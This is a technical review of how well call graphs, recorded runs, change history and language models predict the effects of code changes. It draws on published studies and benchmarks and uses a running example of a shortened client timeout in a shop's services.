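If the payments service can handle only 120 requests a minute, requests start to queue. Payments that used to take three seconds now take more than five, so checkout repeats those too. At worst it sends 300 requests a minute, two and a half times what the service can handle. Engineers call this a retry storm, and it has contributed to real outages. Checkout may also charge a customer three times, because giving up on a reply doesn't cancel the payment.

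Even a complete graph of both repositories wouldn't put the payments service in the estimated set. The search goes from edited code to whatever relies on it, and the payments service doesn't rely on checkout. Checkout calls the payments service, so the extra load goes in the opposite direction to the search.

### How much of a running program the graphs contain

Sui, Dietrich and colleagues (2020), in *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*, compared static graphs with recorded runs of 31 Java programs. Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel (2024), in *DyPyBench*, did the same for Python, in the test of PyCG that Wang and colleagues cite. These are the results of five such studies:

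| Study | Programs | What the researchers ran | Share of what ran that was in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues | 31 Java programs | The programs' own tests and generated ones | Median of 88.4% of methods |
| Helm and colleagues | 4 Java programs | Many inputs from one entry point | 83–95% of calls with class hierarchy analysis (OPAL and WALA), 30–91% with a points-to method (three tools) |
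| Samhi and colleagues | Android apps | Five minutes of random input | 39% of methods, averaged over 13 tools |
| Bouzenia and colleagues | 39 Python projects | The projects' own tests | 49% of calls |
| Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski | 2 Python command-line programs | One project's test script and hand-written scenarios | 11 of 124 functions in one program, 51 of 70 in the other |

These figures aren't directly comparable. A function counts as found if a single path leads to it, so recall is usually higher for functions than for calls. For Batik, an image toolkit, one tool's graph contained 65% of the methods that ran but only 30% of the calls.

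The Python figure of 49% also overstates the problem for impact prediction. Of the called functions that PyCG missed, 59% were methods of Python's built-in types, such as the one that trims spaces from text, and an agent working on a project doesn't edit those. Differences in how the two tools name functions explain roughly another 12%. JavaScript tools also miss calls. Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs*, found that one graph of the web application Juice Shop lacked 15,060 of the recorded calls. Another variant of the analysis ran out of memory at 64 GB.

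Sui and colleagues found that arrows were missing more often because native code had created or supplied the object involved, or because the Java system itself had started the call, than because of reflection, which is often blamed. Turning on support for such features raised the median to 93.5% but greatly increased running time.

Recorded runs are also an incomplete standard, because they contain only what happened to run. Helm and colleagues work out how much this matters. Let r be the share of recorded calls that the tool finds, and c the share of all possible calls that the recordings contain. Then:

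r × c ≤ true recall ≤ 1 − (1 − r) × c

If a tool finds 90% of the recorded calls and the recordings contain 60% of all possible calls, its true recall is between 54% and 94%. This range is valid only if the recorded runs and the graph start from the same entry points. Tests often call functions that users cannot call directly, so recall measured against tests can be too high or too low.

A missing arrow can shrink an impact set by more than recall suggests, because it cuts off everything behind it. If a graph held 90% of the real arrows, gaps were independent, and an effect had to travel along one particular chain of five arrows, the chance of finding it would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. Real gaps aren't independent, and there may be other routes, but the loss can still be severe. In asciinema, a program that records terminal sessions, the free code analysis tool Joern found no path to 123 of the 134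 functions. When Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski ran the program, 113 of those 123 functions executed. Adding four missing arrows connected 50 of them. Asciinema chooses its command (record or play, for instance) by passing a class around as a value, which Joern failed to track.

That result is extreme partly because the researchers chose programs for which Joern's output differed from a handmade graph. But the handmade graph was unreliable too. Both listed the same 66 asciinema functions as unreachable, but 57 of them ran.

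A tool would be more useful if it could detect when its graph was incomplete. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule that changes "unreachable" to "unknown" when a function looks suspicious, judging mostly by its name and file. The rule relabeled 62 of the 113 functions. It relabeled none of the five security warnings that Joern's graph had marked as unreachable, although all five were in functions that ran. The missing arrow was often several calls away, where a check on the function itself could not detect it.

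Rafieian and colleagues got better results by adding warnings where the analysis tool stops analyzing the code. An AI agent compared recorded graphs with static graphs for three Java tools and looked for the cause of each call the static graphs missed. It had to support each explanation with a test case, a check on the running program and a warning inside the tool. The researchers estimate that warnings learned from some programs cover 74% to 92% of the missed calls in others. On eight new programs, the warnings flagged 75% to 83% of the causes.

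They didn't measure false alarms, and they excluded calls that Java's own library or runtime system makes, which Sui and colleagues found to be a large source of gaps. Still, a gate could use such warnings to hold back a change when the graph around it is doubtful. Agents can also write code that is easier to analyse. A coding agent given the reports rewrote programs to avoid the troublesome patterns. This removed 30 of 47 missed calls, and the generated tests still passed.

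### When the arrow is there but the effect is unclear

Finding every missing arrow would add export to the shop's estimated set, but the two false alarms, stock and refund, would remain. Their arrows are correct because both components do wait as long as the client's default allows.

Export needs a better graph, which could come from recorded runs or from the dependency lists that engineers write for the build tool. A better graph wouldn't help with stock and refund, because what happens there depends on how quickly their replies arrive, and that isn't in the code. A record of reply times would supply this information. For example, if 2% of checkout's replies took longer than five seconds last month and none of stock's did, a reviewer would know to worry about checkout rather than stock.

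Many small edits, such as changes to a default, a limit, a price or the wording of a message, can have effects that the dependency graph doesn't show. The graph may include every dependency, and the code on both sides of each one may look fine, but whether the effect matters depends on the values passed between them.

### When a prediction can be exact

Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, but tools can still reliably detect some effects of certain changes. Suppose an agent adds a required `currency` argument to the function that charges a card. In a language such as Java, the compiler reports every ordinary call that lacks the argument. It can do this because it checks only whether each call fits the declared types, which is easier than working out whether the call would ever run. As a result, it also rejects some programs that would have worked.

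The compiler's type check covers only what the types express. Pence and pounds can both be whole numbers, so a change that swaps them passes the check. As with a rename, the compiler also misses whatever the program loads by name, and it doesn't check services that another team builds. Some type systems are designed to let some type errors through. Livshits and colleagues cite TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, as unsound but very useful.

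If a change is only supposed to reorganize code, a tool can sometimes prove that the old and new versions give the same result for every input. Edits to comments are the easiest case. If the compiler produces identical output for both versions, the built program behaves the same. Arithmetic is harder. These two lines both find the midpoint of two whole numbers, and on paper they agree whenever 0 ≤ a ≤ b:

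```
old:  (a + b) / 2
new:  a + (b - a) / 2
```

But an ordinary Java integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. If a and b are both 2 billion, the new line gives 2 billion and the old one gives about −147 million. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, too many to try, so a program called a solver turns "the results differ" into a logical formula and searches for values that make it true. If it proves there are none, the two versions are equivalent.

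This works best on short pieces of code without loops. With loops, Rice's theorem applies again, and the solver may never finish. The proof also doesn't cover speed, so a function that returns the same answer in six seconds instead of one will still fail a caller that waits only five. The refactoring commands in code editors, which rename or move code automatically, usually have no such proof. According to Livshits and colleagues, these tools are unsound in practice, especially for programs that do several things at once.

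Fully specified mechanical edits are the remaining case. Compilers already make such edits to speed up code. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* (Xie, Naik and colleagues) explains that soundness for compilers means preserving what the program does. Suppose `old_log(x)` does nothing except call `log(x)`, and a script replaces the first with the second everywhere. People need to check that rule only once, which is why Meta approves whole scripts. To check any one diff, they can run the script again and compare its output with the diff.

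The rule is only as reliable as the test for where it applies. For example, removing dead code is one of the routine jobs Meta gives to RACER. The instruction "Delete every function that nothing calls" is precise, but confirming that nothing calls a function requires a sound graph. In asciinema, a script that relied on Joern's graph would have deleted 113 functions that the program uses.

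## How accurate predicted impact sets are when checked

A call graph that contains most of a program's real calls can still poorly predict what one particular change will affect. Researchers have checked predicted impact sets against the actual impact set, which they determined from failing tests, recordings of a program before and after a change, experts' judgement, or the other code that programmers edited at the same time.

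### Planted faults and failing tests

In mutation testing, a tool plants a small fault in working code, such as turning `<` into `<=`, and runs the tests on the faulty copy, called a mutant. Musco, Monperrus and Preux made about 17,000 mutants of 10 Java projects for *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing*. For each mutant, the actual set was the tests that failed, and the estimated set was every test with a path to the edited method in a call graph. The study therefore measures only the changes in behaviour that the tests detect.

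The researchers took one call graph from an existing tool, JavaPDG, and built three of their own. The basic one contained only calls. The second added class hierarchy analysis, and the third also added fields, so that a method that reads a stored value depends on the methods that write it. These are the average precision and recall for faults in comparisons such as `<`, in four of the projects:

| Project | Calls only | With class hierarchy | With hierarchy and fields |
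|---|---|---|---|
| Lang | 67% / 94% | 64% / 97% | 54% / 98% |
| Sonarqube | 70% / 82% | 69% / 85% | 67% / 86% |
| Jgit | 49% / 62% | 26% / 88% | 15% / 94% |
| Gson | 43% / 58% | 17% / 94% | 15% / 95% |

With each addition, the predicted set includes more of the failing tests but also more false alarms. Adding the class hierarchy barely changes recall or precision in Lang and Sonarqube, but in Gson it raises recall from 58% to 94% and cuts precision by more than half. The project affects these scores more than the kind of fault does, so a score from one codebase is weak evidence about another.

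To the researchers' surprise, the basic graph had the best F-scores overall, but only narrowly. Out of 50 combinations of project and kind of fault, it was best in 18, while the graph with the class hierarchy beat it in 16 and did about as well in 10. Adding the class hierarchy raised the share of mutants with no missed test by about 15 percentage points, so it is the better choice when a missed failure matters more than a wasted test run. JavaPDG's graph scored lowest. It had no usable entry for many of the edited methods, and each of those cases counted as zero.

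The averages also make the individual predictions look better than they were. Gson's basic graph had an average precision of 43% and an average recall of 58%, which would give an F-score of 0.49. But when Musco and colleagues calculated an F-score for each mutant, the average was 0.21. The graph rarely did well on both measures for the same mutant, as high precision tended to come with low recall and vice versa.

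Failing tests are an imperfect standard too. Some tests of Commons IO, a file-handling library, failed because they ran at the same time and used the same folders, not because of the planted fault. A larger problem is that the study counted a mutant only if at least one test failed. The shop's timeout change makes no test fail, so the study would have discarded it. A gate that already runs every test needs impact prediction for the changes those tests miss, such as this one.

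The predictions are still useful for deciding which tests to run first. With the basic graph, each prediction took less than a millisecond once the graph was built, and building it took at most 11 seconds. Running all the tests took between 3 seconds and six and a half minutes.

### Recordings from before and after a change

Dynamic analysis uses what a program does when it runs. Cai and Santelices (2015), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Predictive Accuracy of Dynamic Change-Impact Analysis*, tested the method of this kind that they considered the most cost-effective. It runs the tests on the unchanged program and records when each method first starts and when the program last enters or returns to it. For an edit to method m, the estimated set is every method x for which

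last(x) ≥ first(m)

Anything that runs after m starts might have received something from m. If a test pays for an order and then prints the day's stock levels, an edit to the method that handles payment puts the stock report in the estimated set, even if the report uses nothing from the payment.

The researchers found the actual set by running the same tests on the program with and without the change, recording every statement that ran and every value it computed. A method counted as affected if any of its statements differed between the two recordings. This also measures behaviour, but in more detail than failing tests do, because a different value counts even if no test checks it.

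Researchers tested an impact-prediction tool by making 7,560 artificial changes, one at a time, to eight Java programs of 290 to 102,400 lines. The tool's average precision was 48%, its average recall 55% and its average F-score 0.34. For a typical change, it listed 72 methods, of which 52 were false alarms, and missed about 37 affected methods. One case that the researchers checked by hand shows how false alarms arise. In that case, 18 methods ran after the edited one, but only 8 were affected, because the others never used the changed value.

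The low recall is more surprising, since the method includes everything that ran afterwards. Recall is low because the recording comes from the old version of the program. If the edit sends the program down a different path, the recording may not include the methods on that path. For example, when an edit fixes a crash, the recording ends at the crash and contains none of the methods that will run after that point in the fixed program. Where the old program's runs were at most half as long as the new ones, recall fell to 38% on average, and to 11% for the build tool Ant. Adding more tests would not recover these methods for the inputs in the study, because both versions had already run on the same inputs.

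Cai and Santelices also studied more than 100 changes from software repositories. The tool was less accurate on developers' own commits than on the artificial changes. However, its recall averaged 87% on bug fixes that other researchers had collected for testing studies. A tool's accuracy on artificial changes may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on real ones.

*DISTEA* (2016) applies the same idea to systems whose parts run as separate processes, such as the shop's checkout and the payments service. It found every affected method when tested on changes to five randomly chosen methods, but five are too few to show that it would always do so. Its average precision was 56.9%. For effects in other processes, precision was 51.7%, so nearly half of those warnings were false.

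### Experts' lists for JavaScript

Experts can include effects that no test exercises. In *Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript*, Tavakoli and Alimadadi (2026) used 50 past changes from 10 open-source server applications. Two investigators, one from outside the project, read the code and listed the functions that someone should inspect after each change. They followed written guidelines and settled disagreements by discussion. Their lists mix code that might behave differently with code that might need an edit.

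The researchers wanted to know whether a project's history and its recorded runs point to the same functions. Their tool, Caprese, can use either source or both. From the history, it looks for groups of functions that people have often changed in the same commit. For each group it computes

confidence = commits that changed the whole group / commits that changed the group's members in the current change

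If 12 of the 20 commits that changed the shop's payment function also changed its refund function, an edit to the payment function predicts a change to the refund function with a confidence of 12/20, or 0.6. For the recorded runs, Caprese builds a dependency graph of the calls, events, timers and shared data observed during the tests, then ranks functions by their distance from the edit. The combined version first lists the functions suggested by both the commit history and the recorded runs, then alternates between the two lists.

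A second paper, Tavakoli and Alimadadi's *Caprese* (2026), reports results for 100 changes from the same 10 applications. The table shows the share of the first 5, 20 and 60 suggestions that were on the experts' lists. TARMAQ is an older tool that uses only change history.

| Source of suggestions | First 5 | First 20 | First 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARMAQ | 33% | 25% | 22% |
| History | 51% | 43% | 42% |
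| Recorded runs | 65% | 47% | 29% |
| Both combined | 57% | 46% | 34% |

Recorded runs work better for someone who will check only a handful of functions, and history works better for a long list. Combining them never gave the best average. But of the correct functions among the first 60 combined suggestions, only 22.6% came from both sources, so dropping either one would lose many real effects.

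The two papers differ on which source contributes more. In the June paper, 41.7% of the correct functions were found only through history and 35.5% only through recorded runs. In the November paper, the shares are 34.5% and 42.9%. For several projects the same figures appear under opposite labels, so one paper probably has its columns swapped. The November labels fit the precision results better. In bignumber.js, for example, recorded runs were far more precise than history, but they have the larger share of unique finds only in the November paper. Most of the precision figures for individual projects are also the same or almost the same in both papers, which is odd if the second sample is twice as large. It is safer to count the papers as one study than as two that confirm each other.

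Change history alone revealed many of the links that dependency graphs lack. Some of the linked functions contained near-copies of the same code, while others used the same database, file or outside service, or the same text for a web address or event name. In the shop, history might connect the nightly export to the web client if people had changed them together before. The false alarms came largely from commits that mixed unrelated work and from connections that no longer existed. History also doesn't show the direction of an effect, so it can't distinguish a client change that affects the export from an export change that affects the client.

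These scores may be higher than Caprese would get in live use, because its history included commits made after the change it was predicting. The papers don't report recall, and the experts' lists may be incomplete, so the scores don't show how much Caprese missed.

### Code that people edited together

Commits provide many more known answers to check predictions against. If a programmer edited seven methods to fix a bug, researchers can give a tool one of them and ask for the other six. This tests impact in the sense of what else gets edited.

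However, a commit may contain unrelated edits. Yan, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis*, therefore built a benchmark called Alexandria from bug fixes in which people had labelled the purpose of every changed line, and kept only the methods that belong to the fix. Alexandria covers 910 commits from 25 open-source Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. Each edited method is the starting point for one task, giving 4,405 tasks. Without the labels, the answer key would have been wrong for 606 of them.

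The tasks are hard because an average of only 15 of the 3,346 methods are correct answers, so guessing at random would give a precision of about 0.5%.

Yan and colleagues also built Athena, a tool that uses a small language model to represent each method's meaning as a list of numbers. Athena blends each list with those of neighbouring methods in the dependency graph, then ranks all methods by similarity to the starting one. At least one of its first ten suggestions was correct in 81% of tasks, compared with 70% for a technique based on shared words.

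Much of this success comes from people's tendency to edit methods in the same class together. Yan and colleagues replaced the blending step with a simple rule that moved every method in the starting method's class closer to it. The rule did slightly better than Athena on both of their measures of ranking quality. Someone reading the edited file is more likely to overlook methods in other classes. When the task was to find only those methods, Athena's first ten suggestions included a correct one in 62% of tasks.

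### Ripple

Changing the same method may require different edits elsewhere in the code depending on whether someone is fixing a crash or adding a feature, but neither Athena nor a dependency graph uses the reason for a change. *From Seed to Scope* (Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) presents Ripple, a tool that gives a language model the bug report as well as the code.

One example is a crash in Ivy, a tool that fetches the libraries a program needs. The fix started in a method that resolves conflicts between libraries, but the other edited methods had no call path to it. Earlier commits had changed the three main files together eight times, but seven of those commits also changed other files, and the largest changed 282 files in all. A tool that relied on this history alone would have found the right files along with many wrong ones.

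Ripple works in two phases. The first collects a broad set of candidate methods. It starts with every method changed in up to 100 recent commits that touched the file containing the starting edit, then adds the methods that those call and all the methods in the same classes. On average, this phase rules out 86.4% of a project's methods and keeps 76.8% of those that belong in the impact set.

In the second phase, a language model reads the bug report and the starting method and writes a step-by-step plan for the fix. Ripple divides the candidates into clusters of connected methods and gives the model one cluster at a time, with the plan and a short summary of each method. The model picks the methods it predicts will need editing. Ripple repeats the query several times and keeps only the methods that appear in every answer.

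Yadavally and Nguyen tested Ripple on 100 bug fixes from Alexandria. Half of the fixes changed at most five methods and half changed more.

| Approach | Precision | Recall | F-score | Fixes with at least one correct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit history | 4.9% | 17.1% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Dependencies | 7.6% | 64.7% | 0.11 | 86% |
| Shared words | 11.9% | 25.2% | 0.13 | 44% |
| Athena | 18.0% | 31.2% | 0.18 | 62% |
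| Ripple with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.8% | 32.2% | 0.23 | 60% |
| Ripple with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 38.3% | 0.25 | 70% |
| Ripple with GPT-4o | 28.2% | 36.3% | 0.25 | 69% |

Ripple has the best balance of precision and recall among the tools compared. Even so, with GPT-4o, nearly three in four of the methods it lists need no edit, and it misses almost two thirds of the methods that do need one. For 31% of the fixes, it lists none of the methods that need an edit.

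Its advantage over Athena is mainly in larger fixes, where its F-score was 0.29 and Athena's was 0.18. For fixes of up to five methods, the two had identical precision and recall when the researchers pooled all the predictions, which they consider the better measure for small fixes.

The second phase raises precision from 6.3% to 28.2% but lowers recall from 76.8% to 36.3%, because the model discards more than half of the correct methods it is given. Users can instead have Ripple keep every method that appears in any of the model's answers, rather than only those that appear in all of them. This raises recall to 51.3% and lowers precision to 17.5%. That setting may suit a reviewer looking for forgotten edits, but it still misses about half of them.

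Without the plan, Ripple's F-score drops to 0.17, slightly below Athena's. But a good plan doesn't always lead to the right methods. In another Ivy bug, the program left files open after reading them. The plan was right that the file-closing code needed attention in several similar places, but the model failed to pick out all the methods that the programmers changed. These methods were in two file-reading classes that did similar work but had no calls or data linking them. About half of Ripple's complete failures involved edits like these, which share a purpose but have no direct connection.

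In 54% of the fixes, at least one edited method had no dependency link to the starting point, and Ripple found 16.7% of these methods. A better dependency graph would not help where the code contains no dependency to record.

The three language models date from 2024, and current models are much more capable, so a new test might give considerably better results. A stronger model could keep more of the correct candidates, but Ripple's average recall couldn't exceed 76.8% unless the first phase changed, because the model only receives the candidates which that phase finds. The fixes are also public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

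The test gave every tool a favorable starting point. Alexandria doesn't record which method a programmer edited first, so Yadavally and Nguyen chose the one with the most links to the other edited methods, which requires knowing all the edited methods in advance. When a language model chose the starting point from the bug report alone, Ripple's F-score fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The choice matters less when checking a coding agent's finished change, because the edited methods are already known. A tool like Ripple could then compare its predictions with the diff and point out places the agent may have missed.

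People aren't necessarily better at this. If the amount of change means the number of parts to edit, the practitioners in the 1990s who underestimated it by a factor of three had a recall of at most a third. That is close to Ripple's score, although they were predicting from a request, without a first edit.

### Which scores can be compared

Scores from the same study are the safest to compare, because every tool is tested on the same changes and scored against the same list of answers. Even then, scores can depend on how the study turns a tool's output into a predicted set. Athena ranks all methods, so Yadavally and Nguyen cut its ranking off at the number of methods that Ripple had listed. A different cut-off would have given Athena a different precision and recall.

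Between studies, a higher score may have nothing to do with a better tool. The same predictions from Ripple with GPT-4o can produce very different results:

| How the researchers score Ripple's predictions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, averaged over the fixes | 28.2% | 36.3% |
| Methods, all fixes pooled | 18.3% | 21.3% |
| Files, averaged over the fixes | 60.9% | 62.4% |

Counting files gives Ripple a higher score because it gets credit for the right file even if it picks the wrong method in it. Pooling gives it a lower score here because large fixes count for more, and Ripple misses a larger share of those. The technique Cai and Santelices tested has an average precision of 48%, but only about 28% of the methods in its pooled predictions were really affected.

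Measured accuracy depends as much on which changes are checked as on how the scores are calculated. Alexandria contains only bug fixes that changed at least two methods, so it would exclude the timeout change. The mutation study would exclude it too. Cai and Santelices' comparison of recordings could include the change but would miss its effects on checkout and export, because the tests don't trigger them. Of these standards, only an expert's list would be likely to contain those effects.

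The biggest limitation of benchmarks made from commits is that they show which code people edited, not which code the change harmed. A programmer who edits a second method along with the first has usually dealt with the effect there. Harm is more likely in code that nobody thought to edit, which these benchmarks count as unaffected. A correct warning about that code would count as a false alarm and lower the tool's precision. None of these studies recorded whether a change caused an incident, so a recall of 36% doesn't mean that a tool would catch 36% of harmful changes.

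## Language models as predictors of what a change will do

A shorter timeout is harmless in the stock code but loses payments in the checkout code, and a dependency graph treats the two the same way. A language model can judge whether an effect the graph allows would matter in practice, using information the graph leaves out, such as the request behind the change, names, comments, documentation and the conventions of the codebase. Ripple, for example, used the bug report to choose among the methods a broad search had found.

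A model can confuse two functions that have the same name. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes two patches for Django, a Python web framework, both meant to shorten a year to its last two digits. One patch calls `format`, which a model assumed was Python's built-in function, so it concluded that the patches were equivalent. But the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so the patch crashes when it passes a number. An accurate call graph would have identified the right function.

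Researchers test models on three tasks that are easy to confuse: predicting a program's output, judging whether two versions behave alike, and finding the fault in a proposed change. For the timeout change, the first task is to work out what checkout returns when a reply takes eight seconds, and the second is to work out whether the old and new clients ever behave differently. Finding the fault is closest to a reviewer's job, because the model isn't told where the fault is or whether there is one.

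### Predicting what a program does

CRUXEval, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether a model can predict the output of a short Python function for a given input. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both score 99%. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tried ten new inputs for each of 684 functions. Gemini stayed at 99%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 80% and got every new input right for only 56% of the functions. When a new input made the function crash, Gemini predicted the right error 49% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 15%. The prompt called for a result, which may have led the models to invent one when the function crashed.

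Predicting behavior is much harder in real projects. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) used 480 questions about what happens inside 12 Python projects when particular tests run, with answers taken from recordings of those runs. The models could search and read the code but not run it. A typical question involved about 600 function calls.

GPT-5.4, the best of five models, answered 38% of the questions correctly. It got 70% right when asked which lines or branches ran inside one function during a single test, but 26% when the path crossed several functions. It got 7% right when it had to match the places that set a value with the places that used it. Answers had to match the recording of the test run exactly, but only 7% of the wrong answers that the researchers checked were near misses or formatting errors. Program slicing also traces values,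 so a model's reading of the code is a poor substitute for a slicer.

Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, asked twelve models whether tests from SWE-bench Verified would pass. They supplied all the code that the test executes, which a reviewer would normally have to find. The table gives the precision and recall of the predicted failures for four of the models:

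| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.9% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.1% | 34.5% |

GPT-5.5 was almost always right when it predicted a failure, and it caught three times as many failures as GPT-5.4. With gains that large between versions, scores for older models may be little help in judging newer ones.

The models also estimated how long each test would take. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, but its estimates were typically off by a factor of nearly four. Claude Opus 4.7's were typically off by a factor of 15. Most models' estimates were far too high. Estimates this rough can't be used to determine whether something will finish within five seconds.

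### Training on recorded runs

Models mostly learn from code as text. Meta also trained its Code World Model (CWM), an open model with 32 billion parameters, on recordings of more than 120 million Python functions. Each recording lists the lines that ran and the values of the local variables after each one:

```
call add_postage(price = 3)    {price: 3}
total = price + 2              {price: 3, total: 5}
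return total                   returns 5
```

CWM can continue such a recording for a function it hasn't seen, working out the output step by step. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) tested the effect of this training on smaller models. Adding the recordings raised their score on CRUXEval, which tests simulation of short functions, from 45% to 74%. The share of tasks they solved on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real bugs, stayed at about 18%.

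CWM was also about 94% accurate at predicting whether small programs would ever finish, in a test where half of them never do. Turing's proof only rules out a method that is right for every program, so a model can still be right about most small ones. Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size without CWM's special training, did equally well.

Rahmani (2026) found in *Debugging code world models* that CWM has particular trouble with text. It was right every time on chains of five operations on numbers, lists and other non-text data, but only 25% of the time on chains of five text operations. Models read text in chunks instead of single letters, and the chunks can change when the text does. Long program runs also cause problems because writing out every step can use up the space available for an answer. In Bogomolov and Zharov's test, CWM caught only 21% of the failures.

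A model can also learn from the effects of changes. In *Neural Change Prediction*, Plein, Zidane and colleagues (2026) made small artificial edits to Python programs, ran the edited programs, and trained GPT-4.1-mini on the results. Given an edit, an input and the old output, the model predicted the new output correctly 87% of the time, up from 33% before training. However, the functions averaged only 13 lines, and the training and test edits came from the same set of programs. The result is encouraging for a company that wants a model of its own code, but predicting the effects of a change across a whole shop's code is a much larger task.

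### Judging whether two versions behave alike

Strong models rarely misjudge whether edits change a short program's behaviour. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applied one to five automatic edits to beginners' Python programs, with at most one edit altering behaviour. Qwen3-235B correctly judged 99.7% of 4,500 pairs of original and edited programs. But a model can answer correctly without identifying the cause of a difference. Mistral-Small-24B scored 95% on the same question but named the edit responsible only 54% of the time.

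Ugare and Chandra, who work at Meta, tried the task on real repositories. They counted two patches as equivalent if the same tests pass and fail with both. The model could explore the repository but not run its code. In one setting it reasoned freely. In another it had to fill in a template, which they call semi-formal reasoning:

1. State what each patch modifies and what the tests check.
2. Trace each test through the code with each patch, and predict whether it passes.
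3. If the patches differ, name a test that shows it.
4. Draw the conclusion from these steps.

The template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78% to 89% on 170 deliberately difficult pairs, but the model needed nearly three times as many steps. Even with the template, it judged 17% of the pairs that differed to be equivalent.

The researchers also took 200 patches by an agent that used Gemini 3 Pro, half of them correct, and had Claude models compare each one with the known fix:

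| How the model worked | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the patches alone | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, with the full edited files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Free exploration of the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploration with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

A simple comparison of the patches' text reached 73%. In the remaining errors, Opus had assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed how an outside library behaved from its names, or noticed a real difference and dismissed it.

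Checking changes at a gate would be harder, because there is no known correct fix to compare a new change with. The definition of equivalence is also too weak for some changes. The shop's tests all pass whether the timeout is 30 seconds or 5, so under this definition the agent's edit has no effect.

### Finding the fault in a proposed change

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) traced known bugs in open-source Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, then had AI reviewers examine 174 of those pull requests. The best reviewers, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments counted as useful. Style suggestions could count as useful, so developers may like a reviewer that misses nearly every serious bug.

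The researchers removed bugs that a model judged impossible to detect from the code, which probably made the test easier. But the basic reviewers made only one pass over the diff, and an agent that explores the repository might find more. The scoring is also uncertain. Language models decided which comments were useful, and one of them agreed with the majority of three human experts on 72% of a sample. The experts agreed with each other on only 48% to 75%.

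*OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports both false alarms and missed faults. Its precision is the share of comments that match a known issue, so a correct comment about an unlisted issue counts as a false alarm.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 13% |

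The tool's developers made this comparison, so the tool's lead in precision needs independent confirmation. But every setup found less than a third of the issues, which is consistent with the result of Pereira and colleagues.

A clean review from such an agent is weak evidence that a change is safe. If one change in ten has a fault and the agent finds a third of the faults without raising false alarms, a change it passes still has about a 7% chance of being faulty. Pereira and colleagues advise using these agents to assist human reviewers, not to decide which changes are merged.

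The GPT-5.2 reviewer did slightly better on serious faults, finding 46% of the high-severity bugs and 27% of the medium ones. But *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people with AI help reported a larger number of minor issues, but not of serious ones. The AI may have found serious faults that those people would have noticed anyway.

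Missing context explains some of the failures. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said that AI comments were incomplete at least half the time, and 32% reported wrong feedback because the AI lacked unwritten project knowledge. But *SWE-PRBench* (2026) found that giving AI reviewers whole files without any structure made them worse at spotting problems that depend on context. In *CR-Bench* (2026), the earlier version of Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, no AI reviewer found any of the memory faults, which hardly show in the code and which people usually diagnose from records of a running program.

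### What a model could predict about the timeout change

A capable agent reviewing the shop's change could start by noticing that the request was about one slow test, but the edit changes a default that several components share. A text search for the client's name would find the export's configuration file, which is not in the call graph.

The agent could predict from the retry loop in the checkout code that replies slower than five seconds would cause a retry storm at the payments service. A backwards search of the graph would miss this. The agent could also suggest giving the slow test its own timeout.

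All of this depends on an "if", and the repository doesn't show whether replies are ever that slow:

| What the repository shows | What only the live system shows |
|---|---|
| Checkout, stock, refund and export use the default timeout | How long each of them waits for replies |
| Checkout tries each payment up to three times | How many requests a minute the payments service can handle |
| The setting `CLIENT_TIMEOUT` can override the default | Whether the live machines use that setting |

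A model might predict that payments are slow, because they often are, but it would predict the same for a shop where every payment takes one second. Its most useful output is a precise question about reply times. If the agent has access to monitoring records, it can look up the answer before the change is applied. Otherwise, the change should wait until someone with access has checked.

### When the author and the reviewer are similar models

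The usual objection to having AI check AI-written code is that similar models miss similar errors. If an agent confuses Django's `format` with Python's, a reviewer based on the same model may make the same mistake and approve the patch.

Let p be the share of changes in which the author makes a mistake, q the share in which the reviewer would misjudge the code, and ρ the correlation between the two. The share of changes in which both go wrong is

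pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If p is 10%, q is 20% and the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the author and the reviewer are both wrong in 2% of changes, and the reviewer catches four fifths of the author's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 8% of changes, and the reviewer catches only a fifth of the author's mistakes.

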